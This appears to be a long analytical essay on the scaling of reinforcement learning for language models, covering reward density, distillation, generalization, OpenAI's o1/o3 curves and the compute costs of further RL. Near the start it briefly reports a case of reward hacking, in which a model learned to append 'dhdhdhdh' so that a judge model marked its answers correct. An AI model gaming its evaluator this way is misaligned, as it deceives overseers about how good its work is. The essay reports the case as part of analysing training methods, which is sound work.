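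Partial credit can make a large difference to how much a model learns. In one test in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a base model learned the target behaviour 10.0% of the time with a sparse reward and 48.8% with a dense one, which gives partial credit. In a harder test, the model's starting point mattered more than the density of the reward. The base model scored zero with both rewards, while a model already prepared by supervised finetuning reached 100% with either.

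Developers can also score each step of an attempt, which would address Karpathy's complaint directly, but he said the scores are hard to produce. A program can compare a final answer with the correct one, but judging a partial solution usually takes another language model, which the model being trained learns to fool. He recalled a run in which the reward suddenly became perfect because the model had learned to end its solutions with the string "dhdhdhdh", which led the judge to rate them as correct. In his view, such judges work for 10 or 20 updates but not for 1,000.

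On-policy distillation gives the densest feedback of these options, because a stronger teacher model rates every token of the model's own attempt. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* presents it as a remedy for the fixed number of bits of information that RL provides per episode, and by October 2026 *DIAL-OPD* (2026) described it as a standard part of post-training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a direct comparison by Qwen3's developers, in which distillation scored 74.4% on the AIME after 1,800 GPU-hours and RL scored 67.6% after 17,920.

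That saving of about tenfold is large, but far smaller than the bit count would suggest, since feedback on every token should provide thousands of times more information than one reward per episode. Two papers from late 2026 help explain the difference. *1% of Tokens Can Be Enough* (2026) found that rating only 0.1–1% of the tokens could match or beat rating all of them. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that many tokens push the model in nearly the same direction, so counting them overstates how much there is to learn. If only 1 token in 100 or 1,000 matters, a 10,000-token attempt contains 10 to 100 useful ratings. Both papers studied distillation, and pretraining text may be different, but they are a reason to distrust any ratio that treats all tokens as equally informative.

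Distillation also needs a teacher that is already better at the task, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses. The GPU-hours above leave out the training of that teacher, which often involves RL. Denser signals therefore make copying an ability take much less compute than creating one. A developer with the strongest model has no better one to learn from. It can let the model teach itself after showing it the solution, but *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found that this lowered the maths scores of reasoning models by up to 17%. In code repair, *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) reports that token-by-token distillation could not replace scores for each step, because it spread the feedback over too many unimportant tokens.

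### From information to capability

Ord warns that his figures are upper limits. A model may learn less from either kind of training, so a higher limit does not guarantee more learning. He still thinks a millionfold gap must have some practical effect.

Pass-or-fail training becomes more expensive as tasks get longer, because a million-token attempt costs about 100 times as much as a 10,000-token one but still returns a single bit of information. However, a limit on the information in one episode does not limit how many episodes a developer can run. DeepMind's Go programs, which both Ord and Douglas cite, surpassed the best human players even though each game ends in a single win or loss.

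On a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, a constant 10,000-fold disadvantage in information per token moves the whole line to the right but leaves its slope unchanged, so a large ratio does not by itself make the returns shallow. The slope falls only if the information per token keeps shrinking during training, which does happen when episodes get longer. If episode length grows in proportion to the number of episodes so far, total compute grows with the square of that number, and 100 times the compute allows only ten times the episodes. That would halve the slope for a model that improves with the logarithm of the number of episodes. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates the slope from published training curves, so his estimate has to be judged on those curves.

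Ord suspects that RL gives a model depth without breadth. The bit count cannot settle this either, because it measures how much a model learns from a task, not how far that learning carries over to other tasks.

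## Whether training on many separate tasks produces general ability

Suppose RL teaches a model to work in Excel. If the model can then handle accounting software it has never seen, developers need only enough environments to cover the main kinds of office work. If it has learned only Excel, they have to pay for a separate environment for almost every program and job.

### The objection to purpose-built environments

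In *Dario Amodei*, Patel took Sutton's argument about custom-built environments to mean that AI companies are "scaling the wrong thing", because a model that needs them may lack whatever lets people learn. He said he was unsure whether Sutton held this view. Patel also asked why companies pay for environments that teach models to use Slack or a particular programming interface if models that learn on the fly are already emerging.

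Sutton goes further, objecting to models that learn from people and then stop learning. He is hardly an opponent of reinforcement learning or of scale, since he helped pioneer the field and Amodei considers Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" basically the same as his own hypothesis about compute. According to Sequoia Capital's October 2026 podcast page, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his former student Javed have founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They hold that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations. They call synthetic data "a big mistake", and Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

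Better transfer between environments would answer Patel's objection but not Sutton's. A model could learn broad skills in training and still be unable to update its parameters when the world differs from the simulators. Updating a model continuously often causes catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning erases old skills, though Sutton thinks this problem can be solved.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024 and now head of Safe Superintelligence, divides recent AI history into three periods. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarizes them as an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research starting in 2026, give or take a few years. By these dates, the first big increases in RL compute came in the age of scaling, as it was ending. Sutskever could be right about the need for new ideas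 even if RL keeps improving models, since his claim is about where the next large advances will come from, but the loose dates make that claim hard to test.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Ryan Greenblatt*, a critical commentary, describes Patel's more specific position in 2026 as the view that AI learns to do a thing only from many verifiable examples of it, though it can combine what it has learned in modestly new ways. Patel said he did not see how a model could learn to do what Henry Kissinger or Steve Jobs did without the relevant data. He said this would be like expecting Anthropic's Mythos model to be very good at coding without the coding environments that had improved it.

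A reader of the commentary replied that the answer depends on how one describes the "thing". Developers had no examples of an AI with today's abilities to train on, so the examples must have been of something simpler. If the unit is "using Excel", every program needs its own environment, but if it is "reading a table" or "checking a total", a modest number of environments might cover much of office work. Patel's rule can't be used to make a clear prediction until someone specifies the size of the unit.

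### Amodei's comparison with GPT-1 and GPT-2

Amodei told Patel that the puzzle was real but probably did not matter, and called it a "red herring" to treat RL as different from pretraining in this respect. He recalled OpenAI's work on its first GPT models. GPT-1 learned from about a billion words of literary text, which he remembered as mostly fan fiction. Researchers tested how well such models predicted other kinds of writing and found that getting better at fan fiction did not help much elsewhere. GPT-2 learned from a broad collection of web pages linked to on Reddit, and models began to generalize only with data that broad.

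His example was linear regression, which nobody had set out to teach the model. When shown a list of houses with their sizes and prices, the model continued the pattern, in effect performing a rough regression on data it had never seen.

Amodei believes RL is repeating this history as it moves beyond maths and code, and he expects models to generalize more as the range of tasks widens. He would not speak for other companies, but said Anthropic does not build environments to cover every skill, just as it does not use pretraining to show a model every possible sentence.

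Amodei conceded that models need far more data than people do, since pretraining uses trillions of tokens and no person sees trillions of words. He attributed the gap to the fact that a model starts from random parameters, while evolution gives the human brain a great deal of structure before any learning begins. He therefore placed pretraining and RL somewhere between evolution and human learning. Models do learn quickly from material within their context, the text they can take into account at once, which can run to a million tokens. This explains why training might need so much data without being misguided, but Amodei said he did not know the full answer.

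The GPT-2 comparison shows that a training method can look narrow because its data are narrow, but it is weaker as a forecast of how RL will scale. GPT-2 was much larger than GPT-1, so broader data may not account for all of the difference. Researchers in that period could also measure generalization directly, by testing a model on kinds of text left out of its training. The RL equivalent would be to train models on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 environments and test each model on programs and jobs that none of the environments included, but Amodei described no such result.

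Amodei also gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to outside shocks such as a war over Taiwan, and the rest to the possibility that models master everything verifiable but carry that ability over only partly to work that is hard to verify. Patel objected that if the models generalized, the distinction between the two kinds of work would matter less, as it does for people. Amodei answered that Anthropic already saw substantial generalization from verifiable to unverifiable work.

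### What would take the place of web text

Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, explains why crawling the web kept improving language models. After developers removed duplicates, almost every additional page contained something new, whether a fact or an unfamiliar kind of typo, so the models did not simply memorize. Most of the raw text was junk, and cleaning cut Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes. But the remaining text was still enormous and varied, and people had already written it for their own reasons.

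By this standard, the RL equivalent of web text would be a very large supply of tasks that differ in substance, can be scored reliably and cost little to obtain. Code repositories with tests come fairly close for programming. Most office work leaves no comparable record with a score, so developers have to build the tasks.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimated in September 2025 that a leading company could reasonably spend 5% of its budget on training environments, which could come to $1 billion a year. That would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, the price of about an hour of a decent engineer's time, or 100,000 at $10,000 each.

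Training on these tasks also costs money. Greenblatt guessed that a hard software task would use $10 to $1,000 of compute, for 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. Mechanize, a company that sells environments, assumed longer attempts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, or $7.50 each. If each task is used five times, with 64 attempts each time, the 320 attempts cost $2,400. Compute for 10 million such tasks would cost $100 million to $10 billion at Greenblatt's prices and $24 billion at Mechanize's. Compute could therefore cost much more than building the tasks, at least when they are cheap to build but demanding.

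Developers may find it harder to buy varied training environments than to buy a large number of them. Greenblatt expected engineers to produce environments in batches of somewhat similar ones, which makes each one cheaper. But a thousand variants of one spreadsheet exercise probably contain much less new information than a thousand web pages by different people.

Some of Greenblatt's readers suggested existing sources of varied tasks instead. One proposed the roughly 150,000 games sold on the platform Steam, with a simple record of whether the AI had beaten each one. Another suggested using Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive worlds, to make game environments for less than the cost of an hour of developer time. A third said developers could automatically collect the online connectors that let models use outside software, and that some already were, but did not expect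 massive value from it. Games come closest to the web in number and variety, though skill at games might not carry over to office work.

### Whether better environments would bring a sudden jump

Greenblatt made these estimates while arguing against the popular optimistic idea that companies had scaled RL compute using poor tasks, so models would leap ahead once good environments arrived. He agreed that better environments would drive a substantial part of future progress, but expected them only to keep progress on its existing trend.

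He reasoned that better environments had probably already driven much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so the trend included their effect. A steady trend is the sum of many advances, each of which feels like a breakthrough to the people working on it, and progress would slow without new ones. Moving staff to work on environments also takes them away from other work that was probably almost as useful.

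Greenblatt also considered whether models might soon build their own environments and set off a rapid cycle of improvement. He expected no sudden threshold, since models would help people build mediocre environments well before they could build good ones alone. He guessed that human engineers take a few days to make a good new class of environments. To do this alone, he thought, models would need at least 80% reliability on tasks that take a person 24 working hours. He expected them to reach that level in about three years. Pachocki's remark in March 2026 that models would soon work alone for a couple of days may point to a faster pace, though he gave no reliability figure, and a model's working time differs from a person's.

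Another hope was that companies had been mishandling their largest training runs and would soon fix the problems. Greenblatt thought the fixes were unlikely to increase effective compute more than fourfold, or about half a year of progress.

Several readers disagreed with him. One doubted the trend itself because the best-known measure, METR's estimate of how long a task AI can complete, was noisy and covered only about two years at the recent pace. Another argued that companies take around two years to turn a new idea into a good frontier model, so well-executed RL would arrive only in 2026 or 2027. The reader who proposed the Steam games expected a sudden leap once there was a suitable set of tasks for using computers through graphical interfaces, which models were then bad at.

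Others argued over whether GPT-5, then less than a month old, was already above trend. One reader found it far better than earlier models at fixing a real codebase, while another found it much worse than Anthropic's models. They may have been using it in different software. The first used Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool, and reported that GPT-5 did much worse in Cursor, a rival tool. A reader took this as evidence that RL inside OpenAI's own tool had been important. These are anecdotes, but if that explanation is right, some of the model's skill depended on the setting where it was learned, as Patel's view predicts.

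Greenblatt's argument is about the speed of progress and doesn't settle whether training on many tasks produces general ability. Progress could stay on trend because skills transfer well, or because companies keep buying more environments to make up for poor transfer. His forecast also has a mixed record so far. If nostalgebraist is right that large-scale RL caused Anthropic's faster progress from late 2025, at least one company got the kind of acceleration Greenblatt thought unlikely.

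### Why RL has worked better than expected

Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill, who are on neither side of the dispute, discussed with Patel in September 2026 whether training on many separate tasks produces general ability.

O'Neill compared RL to a phase transition, like water freezing. In 张's account of the discussion, O'Neill said a model's pass rate on a single task may jump from 0.5% to 90%. When pass rates on dozens of tasks jump at different times, the average rises steadily. Skill at shorter tasks also tends to carry over to longer ones, which helps the average rise.

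If scores on ten tasks each jump by about 90 points at different times in a training run, the average rises in ten steps of about nine points. With a thousand tasks, the steps are too small to see. The smooth gains Amodei reports across many tasks could therefore come from a model that learns its skills one by one, and only tests on tasks left out of training could rule that out.

Schulman put more weight on generalization. He said that some of the most important advances in AI had been kinds of generalization that nobody had good reason to expect. Predicting text worked even though some people in OpenAI's early days thought it would never lead to intelligence. They expected noise to drown out the important parts, which make up very little of the loss. He described the carry-over from verifiable tasks to less verifiable ones as another such surprise. This history is a reason to distrust confident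 arguments that RL cannot generalize, but it gives little basis for predicting how far RL will generalize.

Millidge also said that RL already generalizes in practice. But if most of the gains come from mid-training, as he estimates, much of the breadth attributed to RL environments may come from synthetic text the model was trained on before RL. Developers who want more general models might then gain more from broadening that text than from building more environments.

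O'Neill added that RL changes a model's parameters very little, so it adds little new knowledge but preserves general abilities better than supervised finetuning or on-policy distillation, which both cause forgetting after several hundred small updates. Schulman had also noticed that models lose breadth after RL and keep reusing the same themes and character names in their stories.

### The gap between training and real work

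A model that does well in every training environment may still do less well at real work. Asked what could prevent superintelligence by 2036, Millidge named a lasting "sim-to-real gap", the robotics term for the difference between performance in simulation and in the world. In that scenario, models would excel at anything people put into a benchmark or an environment but keep falling short elsewhere. He considered this unlikely because of the generalization he had seen.

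Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, takes the gap more seriously. The robotics company Figure taught a robot to walk in simulation, and the skill transferred to the real robot without changes. In another experiment, a simulated hand that learned to hammer by trial and error gripped the hammer awkwardly. A hammer, unlike a floor, moves in response to the robot, so a small error in the simulation can teach a technique that fails in reality.

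Lee thinks programming and maths are more like walking. Code follows the same precise rules in training as at work, and a proof that passes a checker such as Lean is likely to satisfy mathematicians too. Most other white-collar jobs involve dealing with people, whom nobody can simulate accurately. He therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt those jobs in 2027 or 2028.

He identifies a difference between web text and RL environments that Amodei leaves out of his comparison. Web text is fixed, but an environment has to react plausibly to whatever the model does. Developers can pay for more environments, but they may still be unable to simulate a client or colleague convincingly. A model that generalizes well can cope with an imperfect simulation, so how much this limits RL again depends on how well models generalize, which is still unknown.

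The three researchers' forecasts differ partly on this point. They estimated when an AI could carry out a month-long remote project with colleagues. O'Neill expected this in about one year if the software offered good programmatic interfaces and two if the AI had to use a browser. Schulman also said about a year, but expected the AI to be better at some things than others. Millidge said three years, because real jobs contain so many scattered minor tasks. He expects some fields to lag even after AI surpasses experts in most, because nobody has used the compute to train for them. That forecast assumes a fair amount of field-by-field training.

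Patel has since changed his own forecast. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected it by 2030. Based on AI's progress in verifiable fields, he thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and that automated research will then produce systems as good as the top experts in every field.

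In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published on 24 November, Patel still maintained that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He called it "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. The two positions are compatible if RL can teach AI research well enough for automated researchers to develop better ways of learning. O'Neill doubts that it can. He thinks AI may need another breakthrough on the scale of RL itself, and that models trained in today's environments might not be able to find it.

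## The o1 and o3 training curves and the cost of going further

The value of another round of RL depends on how steeply a model's scores rise with training compute. Frontier developers have published very few curves that let outsiders measure this, and the two best known come from OpenAI. People who expect more from RL cite these curves because the scores keep rising, while Ord uses them to show how slow the rise is.

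### What OpenAI published

OpenAI released the first chart with o1 in September 2024. Its two panels plot accuracy on the AIME, the left against the compute OpenAI used for RL training and the right against the compute the model used to think when it answered. Both compute axes are logarithmic, and the points on each panel lie close to a straight line. OpenAI concluded that o1 improves consistently with more of either kind of compute.

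OpenAI left the numbers off both horizontal axes, so outsiders cannot tell how much compute any point represents. Ord could still see that each axis covers almost exactly a hundredfold range. When he revised his essay in November 2025, he added another version of the chart from OpenAI that confirms this with relative numbers on the axes.

The second chart comes from the video that launched o3 in April 2025. It uses another version of the AIME, and the score rises from about 26% to 88% as compute increases a thousandfold over o1's training and a further tenfold over o3's. The presenters did not explain what the horizontal axis measured, but Epoch AI thinks it is most likely RL compute alone. If it were total compute, the earliest version of o1 would have had one ten-thousandth of o3's entire training. A model with so little training would probably be hopeless at the AIME, but that version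 scored about 25%.

### How steep the curves are

On the o1 chart, Ord reads a hundredfold increase in RL compute as raising the score from about 33% to 66%. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raises it from about 20% to 80%. To compare the two, he asks how much more RL compute it would take to go from 20% to 80%. On a straight line, the answer is:

increase in compute = 10^(60 ÷ points gained per tenfold increase)

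| Curve | Measured increase in compute | Change in score | Points per tenfold increase | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 | 100 times |
| o1, RL | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 | about 4,300 times |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 | about 7,400 times |

Ord rounds the answer to 10,000, which corresponds to 15 points per tenfold increase, exactly half the inference slope. The rounding makes RL appear to need somewhat more compute than either curve implies. Small errors in reading the chart matter just as much. The answer is 10,000 if the gain on the o1 panel was 30 points, and about 2,200 if it was 36.

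The result also depends on the assumption of a straight line. A logistic (S-shaped) curve through the same end points gives about 11,000 for the o1 panel and 4,500 for the o3 chart. The estimate therefore varies by a factor of a few, but 10,000 is a fair summary to the nearest power of ten.

The inference slope has more support. Ord finds almost the same slope for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, on another version of the AIME, and for many OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. But some models stop improving before they reach 80% or improve more slowly as they think longer.

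Ord also checks the RL slope against finished models. If RL has half the slope of inference, a tenfold increase in RL should raise scores as much as a roughly threefold increase in thinking tokens. OpenAI's comparison of o1 and o3 fits this, as o3 reaches the same scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needs about a third of o3's tokens on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Ord says this would fit if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, but OpenAI has not disclosed the figure, so the GPT-5 comparison doesn't test his rule.

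The effects shown in the two o1 panels also overlap. R1-Zero's responses grew longer during RL, and if o1's did too, some of the gain on the RL panel came from extra inference compute. The slope for RL at a fixed length of reasoning would then be even lower than Ord's figure. But the model can only use long chains of thought well because of RL, so the steep slope on the inference panel is partly a result of RL training. Comparing the slopes as if RL and inference were independent alternatives leaves out that contribution.

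### From a maths score to a GPT-sized jump

Ord's most striking figure is that RL compute would have to grow about 1,000,000 times to bring an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He calls it an educated guess and builds it from three estimates:

1. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute.
2. Matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Ord takes this from Andy Jones's 2021 work on board games and a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson.
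3. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference does. Inference needs three (1,000 times), so RL needs six (1,000,000 times).

With the slopes in the table instead of the rounded one, the result is still enormous, at about 290,000 for the o1 curve and 640,000 for the o3 chart. If better methods doubled the slope of the RL curve, the result would fall much further, from 1,000,000 to 1,000, because RL would then need only as much of an increase as inference.

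The second estimate is the weakest, because both works behind it came out before reasoning models existed, and RL has since changed how well language models use extra inference compute. The third estimate takes an exchange rate from contest maths, applies it to general ability, and extends it across a range 100 times wider than the o3 chart's. RL might do worse than this in fields where answers are hard to check, or better if training on one kind of task helps with others.

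Even by Ord's figures, RL progress has been inexpensive so far. He estimates that by October 2025 the industry had increased RL compute by a factor of about 1,000,000 while at most doubling total training cost. By his conversion, that increase produced roughly one GPT-sized jump. Getting the same jump from pretraining would have cost about 100 times as much as the previous model.

The next millionfold increase would be much harder. Ord pictures replacing each of the 200,000 GPUs that xAI used for Grok 4 with five data centers as large as the original, and running them on five years of the world's electricity. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's emissions implies that training used about 0.3 terawatt-hours. A million times that is around ten years of the world's current electricity use, so Ord's electricity figure is about right and may be too low.

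### What ten times more RL costs

The price of more RL depends on how large the RL stage already is. If r is RL compute as a fraction of pretraining compute, and pretraining stays the same, then:

increase in total cost = (1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r)

If pretraining uses 1 unit of compute, raising RL from 1% to 10% of that amount increases the total from 1.01 to 1.10 units, a factor of about 1.09. Ord uses these numbers to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. Raising RL from equal to pretraining to ten times pretraining increases the total from 2 units to 11, a factor of 5.5. Each further tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by nearly ten. If the curve stays log-linear, every tenfold increase brings the same benefit.

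Whether a 5.5-fold increase in training compute is too much depends on how heavily people use the model. By Ord's exchange rate, ten times more RL improves performance about as much as 3.2 times more inference compute. Suppose pretraining and RL each used one unit of compute. Scaling RL tenfold would add nine units, while reaching the same performance through longer reasoning would add 2.2 times the compute used for deployment. The extra RL would therefore save compute overall if deployment would otherwise use more than about 4.2 units over the model's lifetime, roughly twice the original training total. For the earlier step, which raised RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, the threshold is only 0.04 units.

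Ord notes that frontier developers already spend more on deploying models than on training them. A company with a very popular model could therefore find it worthwhile to spend much more on RL than on pretraining. The next step, from ten times the cost of pretraining to a hundred times, would be harder to justify because deployment spending would have to exceed about 42 units.

### Where known models stand

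Open models give the clearest figures, but some of them are misleading. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10²³ FLOP for RL, less than 1% of the pretraining compute of its base model. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the share was below 0.01%. Both models score well on benchmarks, but before RL they were trained on worked solutions generated by stronger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 in Nvidia's case and OpenAI's o3-mini in Microsoft's. They benefited from RL that other developers had already done, so the small amount of compute they used doesn't show how much it takes to advance the frontier.

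DeepSeek's models are better guides, though the estimates differ. Khatri and colleagues put RL at 3.75% of pretraining compute for R1-Zero. Epoch AI estimated about 20% for R1, assuming that the model generated some 2 trillion tokens during RL, at a cost of about $1 million. That looks high given what DeepSeek later disclosed about R1-Zero, which made 5.3 million attempts at problems during RL. If each attempt took roughly 12,000 tokens, as R1 used on an AIME problem, the total would be about 64 billion tokens, some 30 times fewer than Epoch AI assumed. R1 went through further training of its own, but the lower estimate seems closer to the truth.

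By December 2025 DeepSeek had gone further, according to its technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2, which put the post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. Post-training can include methods other than RL, so RL's share may have been smaller.

Grok 4 is the only frontier model whose developer has suggested that RL matched pretraining in compute. A chart in xAI's launch video shows the two as bars of similar size. Epoch AI estimates the total at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest known training run, but warns that its estimates for Grok 4 depend on xAI's often vague public statements.

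It is unclear whether xAI was comparing FLOP or GPU time, which differ because chips run less efficiently while a model is generating text. If the RL stage took as many GPU-hours as pretraining but the chips ran at a quarter of their pretraining speed, RL used only 25% as many FLOP. Cost depends on GPU time, so another tenfold increase in RL would still multiply the total training cost by 5.5.

| Model | RL compute relative to pretraining | Rise in total cost from ten times more RL |
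|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | under 1% | under 1.09 times |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | 1.3 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | over 10%, counting all post-training | about 1.8 times if RL was 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Epoch AI's estimate | about 20% | 2.5 times |
| Grok 4 | about 100% | 5.5 times |

In October 2025 Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached the level of Grok 4 but were probably close. He expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In November he allowed for "another jump or two" from an increase of 10 or 100 times. He also softened his October conclusion that the field may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, writing instead that it may be losing it.

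The second tenfold increase in RL adds much more to the price of training than the first. A developer that spends 10% as much on RL as on pretraining would pay 1.8 times its current total after one tenfold increase and 10 times after two. A developer that already spends as much on RL as on pretraining would pay about 50 times its current total for a hundredfold increase.

### When RL reaches the overall compute limit

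In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that growth in RL compute would slow to the pace of total training compute within about a year. The forecast follows from its own estimates that R1's RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and the largest training runs somewhat more than 10²⁶, a gap of about 170-fold. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, as it had between o1 and o3, and the largest runs grew fourfold a year, RL would catch up in about 11 months. After that, a tenfold increase would take around 20 months instead of four.

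On the o1 and o3 curves, a tenfold increase in training compute brings about 16 points on the AIME. If compute grew fourfold a year, progress from compute alone would therefore slow from 16 points every four months to just under 10 points a year. At that rate, Ord's 10,000-fold increase would take between six and seven years, and his millionfold increase about ten. Epoch AI has also estimated that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a rate that would shorten those times by about 14%.

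Epoch AI thought o3 was very unlikely to be at the ceiling, and that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the progress in reasoning models. If so, models could keep improving quickly after compute growth slowed. It also listed reasons RL might fall short sooner. Developers might run out of suitable problems, the training might not carry over to fields outside maths and code, and a long series of side experiments might cost far more than the final run.

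Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* returned to the cost of experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final training run took less. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to go back to larger runs once it had worked out how to scale post-training productively. On this account, a lack of good methods and pressure to release products quickly were holding RL back in 2025.

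### Claude models under 10²⁶ FLOP

In early December 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute needed to train the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used much less, according to 机器之心's Chinese-language report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the same statement to Kaplan's article on pacing AI development.

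According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish confirmed on Twitter that the total includes post-training, and so covers RL. Without that confirmation, an outsider might have assumed a modest pretraining run followed by a huge RL stage. For most of the year's Claude models, pretraining and RL together used less than a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

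The word "most" allows for exceptions. The commenter Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP for its Mythos and Fable models, and probably for Opus 5.5. He still had to revise his earlier guess that Anthropic initially trained the Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The disclosure makes it less likely that RL at Anthropic had run into a limit on the size of a training run. Suppose a Claude model used the full 10²⁶ FLOP, split equally between pretraining and RL. Anthropic could then increase RL ninefold before the whole run used as much compute as Grok 4, released in July 2025. The increase would no longer be cheap, as Ord argues, but the chips for it would exist.

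A skeptic can ask why Anthropic didn't use more RL compute, since a company competing for the best model would presumably have bought more if it brought large gains. But Anthropic may have had other reasons, because a longer run delays the release and uses chips that could serve customers or run experiments. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all need huge amounts of it. Much of a company's spending on RL could therefore go into research that isn't counted in the total for a single model.

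Kaplan attributes the modest totals to algorithmic progress, which he says has dominated the growth in capabilities. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run. If he is right, Ord's calculation leaves out the main source of progress, because it estimates the effect of more compute with the training method held fixed. But the disclosure cannot be used to check Ord's slope, because Anthropic did not say how much of the compute went to RL or how much each part of training improved the models.

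### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026 Epoch AI replied to Ord. It agreed that when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, adding inference compute often seems more efficient than adding more RL. It also suggested that Ord had understated the returns to inference, since he mostly left out methods such as sampling many answers and choosing the best. But it objected to the 10,000-fold figure and to the idea that inference costs would stay high.

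Epoch AI questioned Ord's estimate of the slope because the o1 chart has missing numbers and few data points. Ord had partly addressed the missing numbers three months earlier, when he added the version with relative compute on the axes. The absolute amounts are still unknown, but the slope does not depend on them. The shortage of data is a stronger objection, because Ord's RL slope comes from one company's models on versions of one maths contest, and small changes in the training set-up can change such a trend.

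Epoch AI also argued that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when it trained o1 and o3, because RL was then a small part of the cost. It expected better algorithms and more varied tasks to have made the curve steeper since then. Khatri and colleagues found that an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though their experiments used far less compute than OpenAI did. If Ord's slope doubled from 16.5 to 33 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, going from 20% to 80% would take about 66 times more compute instead of 4,300 times more.

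This is a good reason not to treat the 10,000 figure as fixed. But nobody outside the companies has measured the slope at frontier scale since o3, and Epoch AI did not offer a frontier curve either. Epoch AI also noted that developers had put much of their effort into applying RL to new fields, which would raise scores in those fields without making the maths curve steeper.

Epoch AI had better data on inference costs. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold over eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It attributed the fall to smaller models that match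 older large ones, more concise reasoning, more efficient software and cheaper hardware.

If inference costs fell tenfold a year, the 30-fold increase that Ord associates with the first reasoning models would disappear in about 18 months, or in a little over two years if they fell fivefold a year. This is a strong argument against the claim that users will keep paying a high price for the same ability. Ord's concern about the newest abilities still applies, because the hardest tasks at any given time would still need long and expensive reasoning when a model first solved them. Epoch AI accepts this, and says RL makes such tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs well.

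The cost figures may also make the trend look better than it is. Developers often make cheap models by distilling expensive ones, and Epoch AI observes that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle and to do especially well on benchmarks. There is probably also a size below which a model cannot be a good general agent, however well its developer trains it. A fall in the price of existing abilities is also weak evidence of what the next tenfold increase in RL will cost.

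### Thinking for longer than in training

Ord's exchange rate rests on the assumption that a developer can always buy a hundredfold increase in inference compute. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that this was not true of early reasoning models and only recently became true of some newer ones.

Suppose a developer trains a model with RL on chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens. The model might improve only until its reasoning reaches about that length, so a budget of a million tokens wouldn't help further. Tillman thinks there is good evidence that o1 and R1 were like this. Alternatively, the model might keep improving at a million tokens or more, although it never saw attempts that long in training. Tillman calls this "compute extrapolation" and believes companies began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields.

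The comparison is between compute per task in training and compute per task in use. A model that thinks for a million tokens still uses vastly less compute than its entire RL run. To stop a few unusually long training attempts from distorting the measure, Tillman defines the limit, N, so that 99% of training compute went to tasks using at most N FLOP each. Performance beyond that point is:

performance = f(N) + p × (f(compute) − f(N))

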